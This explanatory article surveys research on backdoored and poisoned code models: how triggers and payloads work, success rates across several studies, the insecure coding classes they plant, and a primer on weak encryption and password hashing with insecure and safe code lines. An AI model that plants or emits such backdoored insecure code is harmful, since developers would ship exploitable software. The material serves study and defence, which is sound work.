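# Classes of insecure code that backdoored code models are built to suggest

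## What is the payload of a backdoored code model?

A code model is a language model that completes or writes program code. Programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code run on code models. An attacker backdoors a code model by tampering with it so that it behaves normally most of the time but suggests insecure code in a particular context. The insecure code is the backdoor's payload. It can be as short as one constant or function name, and it usually looks like something a working programmer might have typed.

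### How a code model arrives at a suggestion

Given the code before the cursor, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. The software around it appends a likely token, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats until the line or function is complete. Some editors show several candidates with the most probable at the top.

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) trained a GPT-2 completion model on Python code from GitHub. They then had it complete a line that sets up AES, a standard cipher, at the point where the programmer has to name an encryption mode. Among the names that the AES module offers, the model gave a probability of 91.7% to CBC, the mode in the original file, 3.8% to ECB, an insecure mode, and 0.7% to `block_size`, which is not a mode. These probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers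 that training adjusts until the model predicts its training files well. A coding habit that is common in those files therefore becomes a probable suggestion, whether or not it is secure.

Poisoning exploits this dependence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a poisoning attack as one in which an adversary interferes with a model during training. The adversary controls part of the training data in data poisoning and the model's parameters in model poisoning. Training sets for code models draw on thousands of public repositories, and the owner of each can poison the data by changing its files. Model poisoning takes someone in the supply chain, such as whoever runs the server on which the model trains. Schuster and colleagues explain that such a person might prefer altering the weights to altering the editor plugin's source code, because a line of production code normally traces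 back to a named developer and goes through review, while source control typically keeps no history of the weights.

### Trigger and payload

A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The payload is part of the output the model then produces.

In NIST's computer vision example, an attacker inserts a square of white pixels into a picture and the model returns the label the attacker wanted. Attackers have less freedom with code completion, because the developer writes the input and the attacker may have no way to change it. Schuster and colleagues therefore used triggers that developers supply themselves, such as the place in a file where someone chooses an encryption mode. They could also limit the effect to one company, repository or developer by tying it to text that recurs in the victim's files, such as a copyright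 line. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives the example of a phrase in a docstring (the comment that describes a function). *Poison with Style* (2026) uses the formatting style of the prompt, so a trigger need not be a string that a reader would find strange.

Researchers use the terms "backdoor" and "trigger" differently. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack a backdoor only if the attacker has added an explicit trigger, and calls it poisoning if ordinary code for the task elicits the insecure suggestion. Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" more broadly, for any context that activates the attack. The broader sense is more convenient for studying payloads because the same payload can be used in both kinds of attack.

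Schuster and colleagues call the payload the bait, and Yan and colleagues call it the attack target. The word "payload" can also mislead readers who come from conventional security, where it usually means the attacker's own input or code that runs when an exploit succeeds, as in MITRE's *CWE Glossary*. In a database attack, for example, the code model's payload is the badly built query that the developer accepts, while the attacker's payload is the text that someone later sends to the finished website.

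The payload is ordinary source code on a developer's screen. The developer can read, edit or delete it, and it does no harm until it enters a program or someone runs it. How often a model produces the payload is therefore a different measurement from how often developers keep it. The attack success rate is the share of completions, or of prompts, for which a poisoned model produces the payload. If a model answers each prompt ten times and one of the ten answers contains the payload, the rate is 10% by completions and 100% by prompts. The acceptance rate is the share of developers whose finished code contains the insecure suggestion.

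### What makes a payload useful to an attacker

Schuster and colleagues set two conditions for the backdoored model's suggestion. Accepting it could add a major vulnerability to the programmer's code, and it has to look plausible where it appears.

It is hard for a payload to be both harmful and plausible. Code that copies the user's files to an unknown server does plenty of harm, but it would look absurd in the middle of a payroll function. A clumsy variable name would fit in there without harming anyone. A payload can meet both conditions where a small change to the text makes a large difference to security, which is why Schuster and colleagues describe the general case as "a minor corruption of a common coding pattern". Their examples include a loop that runs one step too far, memory that the program frees too early, and escaping of special characters that is almost right.

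In one payload that Schuster and colleagues tested, the insecure suggestion differs from the secure one by a single character. Python's `ssl` module, which sets up encrypted connections, has constants named `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` and `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`. The first selects an obsolete protocol with known attacks against it. The second, despite its name, is an alias for the setting that excludes the obsolete versions, and it was the most common choice in the GitHub code they examined. SSLv3 had also been a default in parts of the module until 2016, so a programmer may well have seen it in working code.

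Familiarity helps the attacker in another way. Programmers already choose ECB and low iteration counts without any prompting, so a confident suggestion to do so meets little resistance. The unpoisoned model had learned the same habits, as its 3.8% for ECB shows. An attacker who picks a common mistake has only to make an existing candidate more probable, whereas recognisable malware would have to displace everything the model has learned about what belongs at that point in the file. (That last step is an inference from how the models work; Schuster and colleagues did not run the comparison.)

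A payload of this type also leaves the program working. Yan and colleagues give an example in Flask, a Python framework for web applications. An unpoisoned model suggests `render_template()` to produce a page, while the poisoned model suggests `jinja2.Template().render()`. Both calls are valid ways to produce the page, so a developer who checks only that it appears would see nothing wrong, but the second call bypasses protections built into Flask.

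### The secure counterpart

Every payload of this sort has a secure counterpart, the safe code that an unpoisoned model would be expected to suggest in the same place. For the Flask payload, it is `render_template()`. Schuster and colleagues call the secure counterpart the "anti-bait" and use CBC as the anti-bait for ECB.

Replacing a payload with its secure counterpart removes one particular weakness, but the surrounding code may still be insecure. Two of the three real repositories in the paper's case studies encrypted data with CBC but misused it, as a reviewer noticed. One did not validate incoming ciphertexts before decrypting them, which might let an attacker recover parts of the plaintext, and the other used a fixed value where CBC needs a fresh one.

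### A vocabulary for weaknesses

Security researchers label payloads with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of kinds of software and hardware weakness that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The Flask payload falls under CWE-79, cross-site scripting, and a switched-off certificate check under CWE-295. MITRE distinguishes a weakness, a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability, from a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody can exploit. A payload is a weakness, and whether it becomes a vulnerability depends on the program around it. For example, a carelessly built query is not exploitable if no outsider can influence its contents. Once a specific vulnerability in a specific product becomes public, it receives a CVE identifier, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* entry explains. CWE entries range from incorrect calculation in general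 to a single misuse of the `sizeof` operator, so the number of CWEs in a study is a poor measure of its scope.

Many weaknesses are best described as a path that data takes through the program. JetBrains' *What Is Taint Analysis?* defines a source as the point where untrusted data enters, such as the line that reads a username from a web request. A sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if it receives such data, such as a database query, a system command or a file operation. A sanitiser, code that checks the data or makes it harmless, should sit between the two.

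MITRE's glossary describes SQL injection, an attack on database queries, as a sequence of steps. The program reads an input from a parameter, incorrectly checks it for dangerous characters, inserts it into a query string, and sends the string to the database server, which processes it. A payload could appear at different steps. A code model might suggest unsafe code for building the query, or it might suggest a check that misses one dangerous character and leave the developer to write the query.

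A static analyser searches for weaknesses without running the program. NIST's *static code analyzer* entry describes it as giving developers feedback on security flaws while they write code. Some rules match a suspicious line wherever it occurs. Others follow data from source to sink. In Semgrep, a widely used analyser, such rules report a finding when untrusted data reaches a sink without passing through a sanitiser. The encryption payload has no such path. ECB is a bad choice whether the plaintext came from a stranger or from the programmer's own configuration file, so only a rule that matches the line itself would catch it.

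### What the attacker still has to do

A CWE number identifies the programmer's mistake in a payload, but it is often more useful for a defender to know how much work the attacker still has to do after the developer accepts the suggestion.

| Kind of payload | What the attacker must still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened protection | Get into a position where the protection matters, such as on the network path or in possession of the stored data | Certificate verification switched off |
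| Flaw that needs hostile input | Reach the running program and send it crafted data | SQL query built by joining strings |
| Code that runs for the attacker at once | Nothing further | Import of a package that the attacker controls |

An attacker who wants a suggested package to do harm must publish it beforehand, but has nothing further to do after a developer accepts the suggestion. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a model produces the name of a package that does not exist, and an attacker registers the name and publishes malicious code under it. The attack in that study steers a coding assistant through malicious add-on instructions, without poisoned training, but a backdoored model could also have a package name as its payload. Such a payload meets the plausibility condition too, because the import line looks like any other and the malicious code is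 in the package, where the developer may never look.

The division is based on what the attacker must do, so payloads with similar results can fall into different groups. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data it should not trust, can let the attacker run code on the server, but it belongs with the flaws that need hostile input because someone has to deliver the data. The table also does not rank payloads by severity. A query flaw on a public website may take minutes to exploit, while a package that runs on a test machine with no secrets and no network access may gain the attacker very little.

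### Insecure code without an attacker

Ordinary models also write insecure code. In BaxBench, a test reviewed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. *Broken by Default* (2026) counted 55.8% of outputs from seven ordinary models as vulnerable. The models reproduce mistakes in their training files. An untampered model that gives ECB a probability of 3.8% will sometimes suggest it.

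An insecure suggestion therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Stronger evidence would be a marked change in how often the insecure line appears when the same request is run many times with and without the suspected trigger. Even that might not establish that anyone planted the behaviour. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) distinguishes injected backdoors, which require an adversary to implant the link between trigger and output, from "natural" ones, and a test of outputs alone could find that the output depends on the trigger in either case.

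## Which insecure behaviours have models been trained to produce?

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers trained code models to suggest weak encryption, obsolete protocols, disabled certificate checks, unsafe deserialization and several kinds of injection. Nearly all of these payloads are familiar mistakes in Python programs. Schuster and colleagues began with the ECB encryption mode, the SSLv3 protocol, and a low iteration count (too few rounds of the hashing that turns a password into an encryption key). Each of these is a single name or number. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TROJANPUZZLE*, used longer payloads of several tokens, which suit models that complete whole functions.

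Three studies widened the range of insecure behaviours. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2024) covered 24 CWE entries, and *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) covered seven. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) listed 15 weaknesses for the CodeBreaker attack and tested three in depth. *Poison with Style* later tested five classes on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

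| Study | Model (all tests in Python) | Weaknesses, with CWE numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-2, Pythia | ECB mode (327), SSLv3, low iteration count (916) | On GPT-2, ECB as top suggestion rose from 0% to 100% of files |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, 2023 | CodeGen, 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters | Path traversal (22), cross-site scripting (79), SQL injection (89), unsafe deserialization (502) | On the smaller model, 20% to 42% of prompts gave the payload at least once in ten completions, depending on the method |
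| Cotroneo and colleagues, 2024 | Seq2Seq, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ | 24 entries in three groups | Vulnerable outputs averaged 19% to 29%, depending on the group |
| Rubel and colleagues, 2024 | CodeGen, 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters | 22, 79, 89, 502, 916, ECB mode (327), certificate validation (295) | 0% to 77% of completions, depending on class, method and model |
| Yan and colleagues (CodeBreaker), 2024 | Fine-tuned completion models | 15 listed, three tested in depth | Insecure suggestions that static analysers and GPT-4 failed to flag |
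| *Poison with Style*, 2026 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and two smaller models | Improper input validation (20), command injection (78), 22, 79, 89 | On Qwen, 67% to 95% of triggered prompts in generated test scripts |

The CWE numbers in the first row are those Rubel and colleagues use for the same mistakes. Every row except the last dates from before 2025. These older rows show that this kind of attack can work, but their percentages are not estimates for current products, because GPT-2, CodeBERT and CodeGen are much weaker than the models in current programming assistants.

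In most of the experiments, researchers fine-tune a model, continuing its training on a smaller set of files, some of which contain the payload. They then give the model prompts it has not seen, at points where a programmer would have to make the security decision, and count how often it produces the payload. The count needs a baseline because ordinary models make the same mistakes. Before any attack, Aghakhani and colleagues' smaller model produced the path traversal payload at least once in ten completions for 12.5% of prompts, but it never produced the payloads for cross-site scripting or deserialization.

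### Taint propagation, insecure configuration and data protection

Cotroneo and colleagues wanted to know whether some types of weakness are easier to plant than others. They sorted their 24 entries into three groups:

- **Taint propagation** (13 entries) covers untrusted data that travels from a source to a sink without a sanitiser. SQL injection, command injection and path traversal are in this group.
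- **Insecure configuration** (four entries) covers unsafe settings and design choices: improper certificate validation, poor privilege management, unsafe handling of XML, and error messages that reveal too much.
- **Data protection** (seven entries) covers weak or broken encryption, predictable random values, sensitive data sent unencrypted, and unsafe deserialization.

The groups follow the categories of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications, which leads to some odd groupings. Unsafe deserialization is in the same group as weak encryption, although it needs hostile input, as injection does. Insecure temporary files are listed under taint propagation, although a program can create one without hostile input. A defender who cares about what the attacker still has to do would group these behaviours differently.

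For each run, the researchers added 5 to 40 insecure examples from a single group to the training set, making up 0.7% to 5.8% of it. An English request that resembled the poisoned examples was enough to trigger the attack, without a special phrase. The test set had 100 such requests, about a third for each group, and the researchers inspected every output by hand because most code analysers need complete programs. The 72 runs covered three models, eight amounts of poisoned data and three groups. CodeBERT and CodeT5+ were pre-trained on large collections of code, while Seq2Seq, an older design, was trained from scratch.

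| Group | CodeBERT, 20 examples | CodeT5+, 20 examples | Seq2Seq, 20 examples | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint propagation | 11.8% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 18.9% |
| Insecure configuration | 27.3% | 36.4% | 9.1% | 24.1% |
| Data protection | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.1% | 28.5% |

None of the unpoisoned models produced a vulnerable output on this test. With the largest amounts of poisoned data, the rate reached about 81% in the most successful run.

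On average, data protection ranked first and taint propagation last. Cotroneo and colleagues attribute this order to the length of the insecure examples. Those for taint propagation averaged about 28 tokens, compared with about 20 for the other two groups, so the model had more to reproduce. Many data protection payloads change a single word or number, such as reducing an encryption key from 2048 bits to 1024.

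The order is fragile, though. It reverses on CodeT5+, and the percentages come from small counts: 14 vulnerable outputs of 34 for taint propagation, 12 of 33 for configuration and 11 of 33 for data protection. In the researchers' analysis, the amount of poison explained 37% of the variation in success, the choice of model 35% and the group less than 4%.

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the type of weakness does not affect whether the attack works. Their data support that for the three groups, on these models. The data are weaker evidence about individual weaknesses, because an average over 13 entries could hide one the model always reproduces and another it never reproduces.

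### Success by class

Schuster and colleagues measured how often the payload was the model's first suggestion. They tested each payload on about 1,500 files, using an untargeted attack, meant to work in anybody's code. After they altered GPT-2's weights, ECB was the first suggestion in 100% of files, up from 0%. SSLv3 rose from 2.2% to 93.0%, and the low iteration count from 0.6% to 100%. Poisoning only the training data produced the same rate for ECB (100%), a similar rate for SSLv3 (90.5%) and a lower one for the iteration count (77.4%).

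The unpoisoned GPT-2 already ranked ECB among its five most probable suggestions in every file, and the attack moved it to the top.

Rubel and colleagues took ten completions for each of 120 prompts (91 for iteration counts) and measured the share that contained the payload. They compared two methods. In the copying method, the model takes one piece of the payload from text already in the developer's file. In the mapping method, which is harder, the model derives that piece from the text using a rule it learned in training. The figures below are for prompts with the trigger, from models whose training set was 2% poisoned.

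| Class | Copying, 350 million | Mapping, 350 million | Mapping, 2 billion | Mapping, 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (22) | 66% | 64% | 77% | 73% |
| Low iteration count (916) | 68% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| SQL injection (89) | 6% | – | – | – |
| ECB mode (327) | – | 57% | 69% | 13% |
| Unsafe deserialization (502) | – | 41% | 14% | 12% |
| Certificate validation (295) | – | 17% | 15% | 22% |
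| Cross-site scripting (79) | – | 1% | 1% | 0% |

A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not run. The trigger made little difference for SQL injection, where the model produced the payload in 6% of completions with the trigger and 4% without it. It also made little difference for ECB on the largest model, where the rates were 13% and 12%. Only path traversal worked on all three model sizes under the mapping method.

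*Poison with Style* has the most recent figures. Its main test used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the researchers chose because it ranked highest among open code models on a public leaderboard in May 2025. They asked for one completion per prompt and used CodeQL, a static analyser, to check whether it was vulnerable. The test prompts came from scripts the researchers generated with the same model before poisoning it, and from real public code that performs the relevant kind of task, such as running database queries.

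| Class | Unpoisoned model, generated scripts | Poisoned model, generated scripts | Poisoned model, relevant real scripts | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (20) | 1.9% | 94.9% | 90.9% | 19,846 |
| Path traversal (22) | 15.7% | 87.6% | 64.8% | 18,300 |
| Command injection (78) | 16.9% | 93.0% | 80.9% | 24,190 |
| Cross-site scripting (79) | 15.6% | 94.1% | 95.2% | 32,706 |
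| SQL injection (89) | 10.4% | 67.2% | 35.3% | 13,638 |

On prompts containing the trigger, the rate of SQL injection rose from 10.4% to 67.2% for generated scripts, and from 4.2% in the unpoisoned model to 35.3% for real ones. Real scripts are closer to what a developer would have on screen, so the lower figure, still about eight times the unpoisoned model's rate, is the better guide to practice.

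### Why these figures do not rank the classes

These results don't support a general ranking of the classes, such as one with path traversal near the top and SQL injection at the bottom, because cross-site scripting's position varies too much between papers. Aghakhani and colleagues found it the hardest of their four classes, and Rubel and colleagues almost never got it to work, but in *Poison with Style* it had the highest rate of any class on real scripts.

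Part of the explanation is that a CWE number covers many different lines of code. For cross-site scripting, Aghakhani and colleagues and Rubel and colleagues both trained their models to produce the Flask payload, a direct call to Jinja2. Aghakhani and colleagues found that call only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 504 occurrences of their path traversal payload and 87 of their deserialization payload. They suggest that the model had to learn something it had hardly seen before, and Rubel and colleagues give a similar reason for their own weak results on cross-site scripting and certificates. *Poison with Style* counted any completion that CodeQL flagged for the weakness, so its model could succeed with more common code. Rarity probably makes a payload harder to plant, but it is a property of the particular line, and an attacker can pick another line from the same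 class.

The SQL injection figures also measure three different things. Aghakhani and colleagues counted only queries with quotation marks around a placeholder, a small mistake that removes the protection from an otherwise safe query. Rubel and colleagues counted queries built with Python's string formatting. *Poison with Style* again counted whatever CodeQL flagged.

Some failures came from the attack method and had little to do with the weakness itself. The low iteration count for password hashing scored 68% under the copying method and 1% under the mapping method, on the same model. Rubel and colleagues attribute the drop to wanting training files that would pass a static analyser. For numbers, this forced them to use a less exact rule, which the model learned badly. The copying method also did poorly with this payload on larger models, where the rate fell to 2% and 19%. Those models tended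 to write 2023 as the iteration count instead of the 20 the attack needed, and the attack failed because 2023 is above the study's minimum of 1,000.

The choice of model can matter just as much. The untargeted attack that made ECB the first suggestion in every file on GPT-2 did so in only 0.1% of files on Pythia, a smaller model with a different design. ECB was still among Pythia's top five suggestions in every file, so a developer who read down the list would have seen it. SSLv3 was Pythia's first suggestion in 92.7% of files. Testing only Pythia would have suggested that protocol downgrades are easy to plant and weak encryption modes nearly impossible.

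The studies also differ in how much of the training data they poisoned. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned 160 files in 80,000, or 0.2%. In *Poison with Style*, insecure examples made up half of the final training set, because the attacker in that scenario trains and publishes the model and does not need to slip files into someone else's data. Within that study, SQL injection had the fewest training samples and the lowest success rate, while cross-site scripting had the most samples and, on real scripts, the highest success rate. The paper suggests that Qwen's safety training made the SQL injection attack less successful. That may be right, but it does not explain why the same training did so little against the other four classes. The smaller number of samples is at least as plausible a cause, and five classes are too few to separate the two effects.

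The trigger also affects how often the model produces insecure code. When the researchers replaced the code-style trigger with a fixed phrase, the type of trigger Hubinger and colleagues used in their 2024 work on sleeper agents, the rate of SQL injection in Qwen's generated scripts fell from 67.2% to 27.5%. The rate of cross-site scripting fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 90.6%.

The papers also measure success differently. Schuster and colleagues report the share of files in which the payload ranks first, Rubel and colleagues report the share of completions that contain it, and Aghakhani and colleagues report the share of prompts with at least one completion that contains it. For deserialization, Rubel and colleagues found the payload in 41% of completions, which becomes 79% when counted by prompts. A low share of completions can therefore still mean that most developers who ask for several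 suggestions will see the payload.

Path traversal is the best-supported class because it worked in every study that reported it separately, on models from 350 million to 32 billion parameters. A low success rate for another class mostly means that one specific payload, planted in one specific way, did not work.

### Side effects and repair

Poisoning mostly did not make models worse at ordinary programming, which makes it harder to detect. In most of Schuster and colleagues' attacks on the weights, GPT-2's top-five accuracy on general completions fell only from 92.7% to about 92%. Rubel and colleagues saw no clear change on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, but their smallest model solved only 5.5% of the problems at the first attempt to begin with, so its score could not have fallen far.

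The drop is easier to see in *Poison with Style*, where the unpoisoned Qwen model solved 85.4% of HumanEval problems. Four of its poisoned versions solved between 79.9% and 82.9%, and the version trained for SQL injection, the hardest class to plant, solved 73.8%. A user without a clean copy for comparison might not notice even this larger drop.

Attempts to remove the behaviour have had mixed results. Rubel and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which deletes the parts of a network least active on clean code and then retrains the rest on such code. On the smallest model, it cut path traversal from 66% of completions to 12%, about the rate without the trigger, and low iteration counts from 68% to 15%. *Poison with Style* retrained a poisoned seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts, without pruning. Improper input validation stayed at 98%, and SQL injection fell from 72.4% to 60.2%.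 A defence designed for backdoors did slightly better, reducing SQL injection to 57.8%. The paper reports that every class stayed above 80% under that defence, but its own figure for SQL injection contradicts this. The two studies used different models, triggers and techniques, so it is unclear whether pruning explains the difference in results.

### What the studies leave out

All six studies used Python. Schuster and colleagues also named payloads that belong mainly to languages like C, such as string functions that can write past the end of a buffer, but did not test them. The five classes in *Poison with Style* also occur in Java and C#, so its results may carry over to those languages, but they do not cover memory errors.

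The weaknesses are also well known. Cotroneo and colleagues built their list from the OWASP Top 10, MITRE's rankings and earlier datasets, and *Poison with Style* took all five of its classes from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Well-known weaknesses are a practical choice because an experiment with thousands of outputs needs a quick way to recognise the payload, and search patterns or analyser rules already exist for them. *Poison with Style* used CodeQL both to choose its training examples and to score the results, so a weakness that CodeQL cannot recognise could not have appeared in the study.

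A missing check on whether a user may see a particular record is much harder to score, because the scorer has to know what the application is supposed to allow. These studies report no separate results for this kind of payload or for importing a package that the attacker controls, so their results don't show how hard either would be to plant.

The sample is less varied than the number of studies suggests. Rubel and colleagues reused Aghakhani and colleagues' function calls for path traversal, deserialization and cross-site scripting, on the same family of models. When the two papers agree about cross-site scripting, they have in effect tested the same line of code twice. Cotroneo and colleagues covered the most entries but reported success only by group, so their figures do not show that a model learned each of the 24.

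The evidence on larger models comes almost entirely from *Poison with Style*. Besides Qwen, *Poison with Style* poisoned Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion. With the trigger, vulnerable code was on average 60 percentage points more common on Llama and 62.4 points more common on the DeepSeek model. Size gave no obvious protection in that comparison. All of these are open models, which anyone can download and retrain, and none of the six studies poisoned the proprietary model behind a commercial assistant. To do that, an outsider would have to get files into the company's training data and have them survive its filtering and later safety training. None of these experiments reproduces that process at full scale.

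Attacks published in 2026 make an assistant suggest similarly insecure code without poisoning its training, through documents it retrieves and comments it reads.

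## How do suggestions weaken encryption, hashing and keys?

The table below pairs five common cryptographic weaknesses in Python with a safe version of the same line. The last column lists what an attacker must obtain to exploit each weakness.

| Weakness | Insecure line | Safe line | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)` | `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)` | The ciphertext |
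| Low iteration count | `pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", pw, salt, 20)` | `pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", pw, salt, 600_000)` | A stolen password database |
| Fast hash for passwords | `hashlib.md5(pw).hexdigest()` | `argon2.PasswordHasher().hash(pw)` | A stolen password database |
| Fixed key | `key = b"0123456789abcdef"` | `key = bytes.fromhex(os.environ["DATA_KEY"])` | The source code and the ciphertext |
| Predictable random value | `token = random.getrandbits(128)` | `token = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)` | Earlier values, or a guess at the starting point |

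The first two are among the payloads that Rubel and colleagues tested.

### ECB mode

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext that only someone with the key can turn back. The AES cipher encrypts exactly 16 bytes at a time, so longer data needs a mode, which is a rule for applying the cipher to each block. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), splits the plaintext into 16-byte blocks and encrypts each one separately with the same key, so identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks.

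Suppose a program encrypts three payment instructions, each 16 characters long. The ciphertext values here are invented and shortened.

| Block | Plaintext | ECB ciphertext | GCM ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `PAY 100 TO ALICE` | `7F3A…` | `09D4…` |
| 2 | `PAY 900 TO CAROL` | `C21E…` | `E85B…` |
| 3 | `PAY 100 TO ALICE` | `7F3A…` | `6C17…` |

Anyone who copies the ECB ciphertext can see, without the key, that the first and third instructions are the same and the second is different. If Alice knows that the first instruction was to pay her, she knows that the third was too. ECB also doesn't protect the order or number of blocks. An attacker who can write to the stored file could copy the first block to the end, and the program would decrypt it as a fourth valid instruction, again to pay Alice.

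GCM avoids both problems. For each message, the program chooses a nonce, a value that it must never use again with that key. GCM encrypts the nonce and a counter together with AES and uses the result to mask one block of plaintext. The counter goes up with every block, so blocks 1 and 3 get different masks and different ciphertext. GCM then computes a tag, a short check value, over the whole ciphertext. When the recipient decrypts the message, the library recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ, as they would if someone had copied a block.

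Repairing the program means changing `MODE_ECB` to `MODE_GCM`, storing the nonce and tag with each message, and checking the tag during decryption. Developers must also re-encrypt the existing data, but nothing can protect copies that an attacker has already taken.

GCM depends on the nonce being fresh. If a program encrypts two plaintexts P₁ and P₂ with the same key and nonce, GCM produces the same mask M for both. The mask is applied with XOR, an operation on bits that cancels itself out when repeated, so an attacker who combines the two ciphertexts gets

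C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ M) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ M) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

When GCM encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, XORing the ciphertexts cancels the keystream. An attacker who knows or can guess part of one message can then read the same part of the other. Reuse also gives the attacker a way to forge authentication tags. A suggestion that uses GCM with a constant nonce is therefore insecure, and a reviewer who looks only for ECB mode would miss it. Y-Security's *Testing for Weak Encryption* (2022), a guide for security testers, lists nonce reuse (CWE-323) separately from broken algorithms (CWE-327).

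Even CBC, which Schuster and colleagues used as the secure counterpart to ECB, falls short of current advice on its own. It mixes each block with the ciphertext of the previous one, which hides repeated blocks, but it has no authentication tag to show whether someone has altered the message. *付録 V*, the Japanese edition of the cryptography appendix to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, disallows ECB and accepts CBC only with a separate integrity check. A model that suggests plain CBC would therefore count as unpoisoned in the experiments, even though its code would not meet that standard.

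In 2013, attackers stole a database in which Adobe had encrypted its customers' passwords with 3DES, an older cipher, in ECB mode under a single key. Customers with the same password therefore had the same ciphertext, and Adobe had stored their password hints beside it in plain text. One customer's careless hint could reveal the password of everyone with the same ciphertext, even without the key.

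Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in April 2020 that Zoom encrypted the audio and video of each meeting with one AES key in ECB mode. Compressed video rarely repeats a 16-byte block exactly, so ECB probably revealed much less about Zoom meetings than about Adobe's passwords. Zoom moved to GCM within about two months.

### Password hashing and the iteration count

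A website can check a password without keeping a copy of it by storing a hash, a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. At login, the site hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored value. This protects strong passwords well, but many passwords are easy to guess. Someone who has stolen the database can hash guesses and look for matches on their own hardware, where the site's limit on failed logins does not apply.

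Password hashing schemes make this more expensive in two ways. The first is the salt, a random value that the site stores beside each hash and mixes in with the password. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, so an attacker has to repeat the guessing for every account. The second is a cost factor. PBKDF2, the scheme in both poisoning papers' payloads, applies a keyed hash function over and over:

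U₁ = HMAC(password, salt), U₂ = HMAC(password, U₁), and so on up to U_c

This description omits a block number that the first step also includes. The final hash is the XOR of all the U values, so an attacker cannot skip any of the c rounds, where c is the iteration count. An attacker must run all c rounds for every guess, while a legitimate login requires them only once.

The computation needed for each guess is therefore proportional to c, so going from 20 iterations to 600,000 multiplies it by 30,000. OWASP recommends 600,000 iterations for PBKDF2 with the SHA-256 hash function. *Increasing the default number of PBKDF2 for existing accounts*, a discussion on the Bitwarden password manager's forum, traces OWASP's figures to calculations by Steve Thomas. He set the minimum number of iterations so that a graphics card costing about $900 could make fewer than 10,000 guesses a second. That corresponds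 to about 6 billion iterations a second, and the other rows of this table follow from that rate.

| Iterations | Guesses per second | A list of 1 billion likely passwords | Every password of eight lower-case letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 million | 3 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6 million | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| 600,000 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 242 days |

These are times for one account on one card. The time in the first row is slightly too short, because each guess also involves some fixed work that matters more when there are few iterations. For a stolen database of a million salted hashes, trying the whole list against every account would take about 39 days at 20 iterations and about 3,200 years at 600,000. With a thousand cards, those times would fall to about an hour and about three years. Even a high iteration count does not protect a password near the top of the list,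 because the attacker reaches it within seconds at any of these speeds.

### Why 1,000 iterations is out of date

Both poisoning papers treat 1,000 iterations as the boundary between insecure and secure. Schuster and colleagues cite it as the recommended minimum, and Rubel and colleagues attribute it to NIST. SandboxAQ's *Password-based Key Derivation* traces the number to the internet standard that described PBKDF2 in September 2000, and notes that OWASP was recommending 10,000 by 2015. According to AQtive Guard's *Password based key derivation*, OWASP recommended 600,000 as of May 2023.

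That is still the usual figure. It appears in *付録 V*, which recommends 210,000 iterations with the slower SHA-512 and allows SHA-1 only in old systems, at 1,300,000. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, also sets a minimum of 600,000 for SHA-256, and its rule of thumb for logins is a delay of about a quarter of a second. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give no number. They advise making the cost factor as high as is practical without harming server performance, and raising it as computers get faster.

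Rubel and colleagues counted a suggestion of 2,023 iterations as a failed attack because it was above the old threshold of 1,000. But guessing passwords hashed with 2,023 iterations takes almost 300 times less computation than it would under today's recommendation. A developer who accepted the suggestion would still have poorly protected passwords. The low success rates for this payload therefore measure only how often the models wrote a number below 1,000, and an attacker might be satisfied with a higher number.

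Vulnerability databases now treat the old minimum as a flaw in itself. Vulners' *EUVD-2026-36470* reproduces an entry on a Perl PBKDF2 module whose earlier versions default to SHA-1 and 1,000 iterations. The entry contrasts that default with figures of 220,000 to 1,400,000, depending on the algorithm. No attacker planted the default, and a reviewer would see no suspicious number in a program that relied on it.

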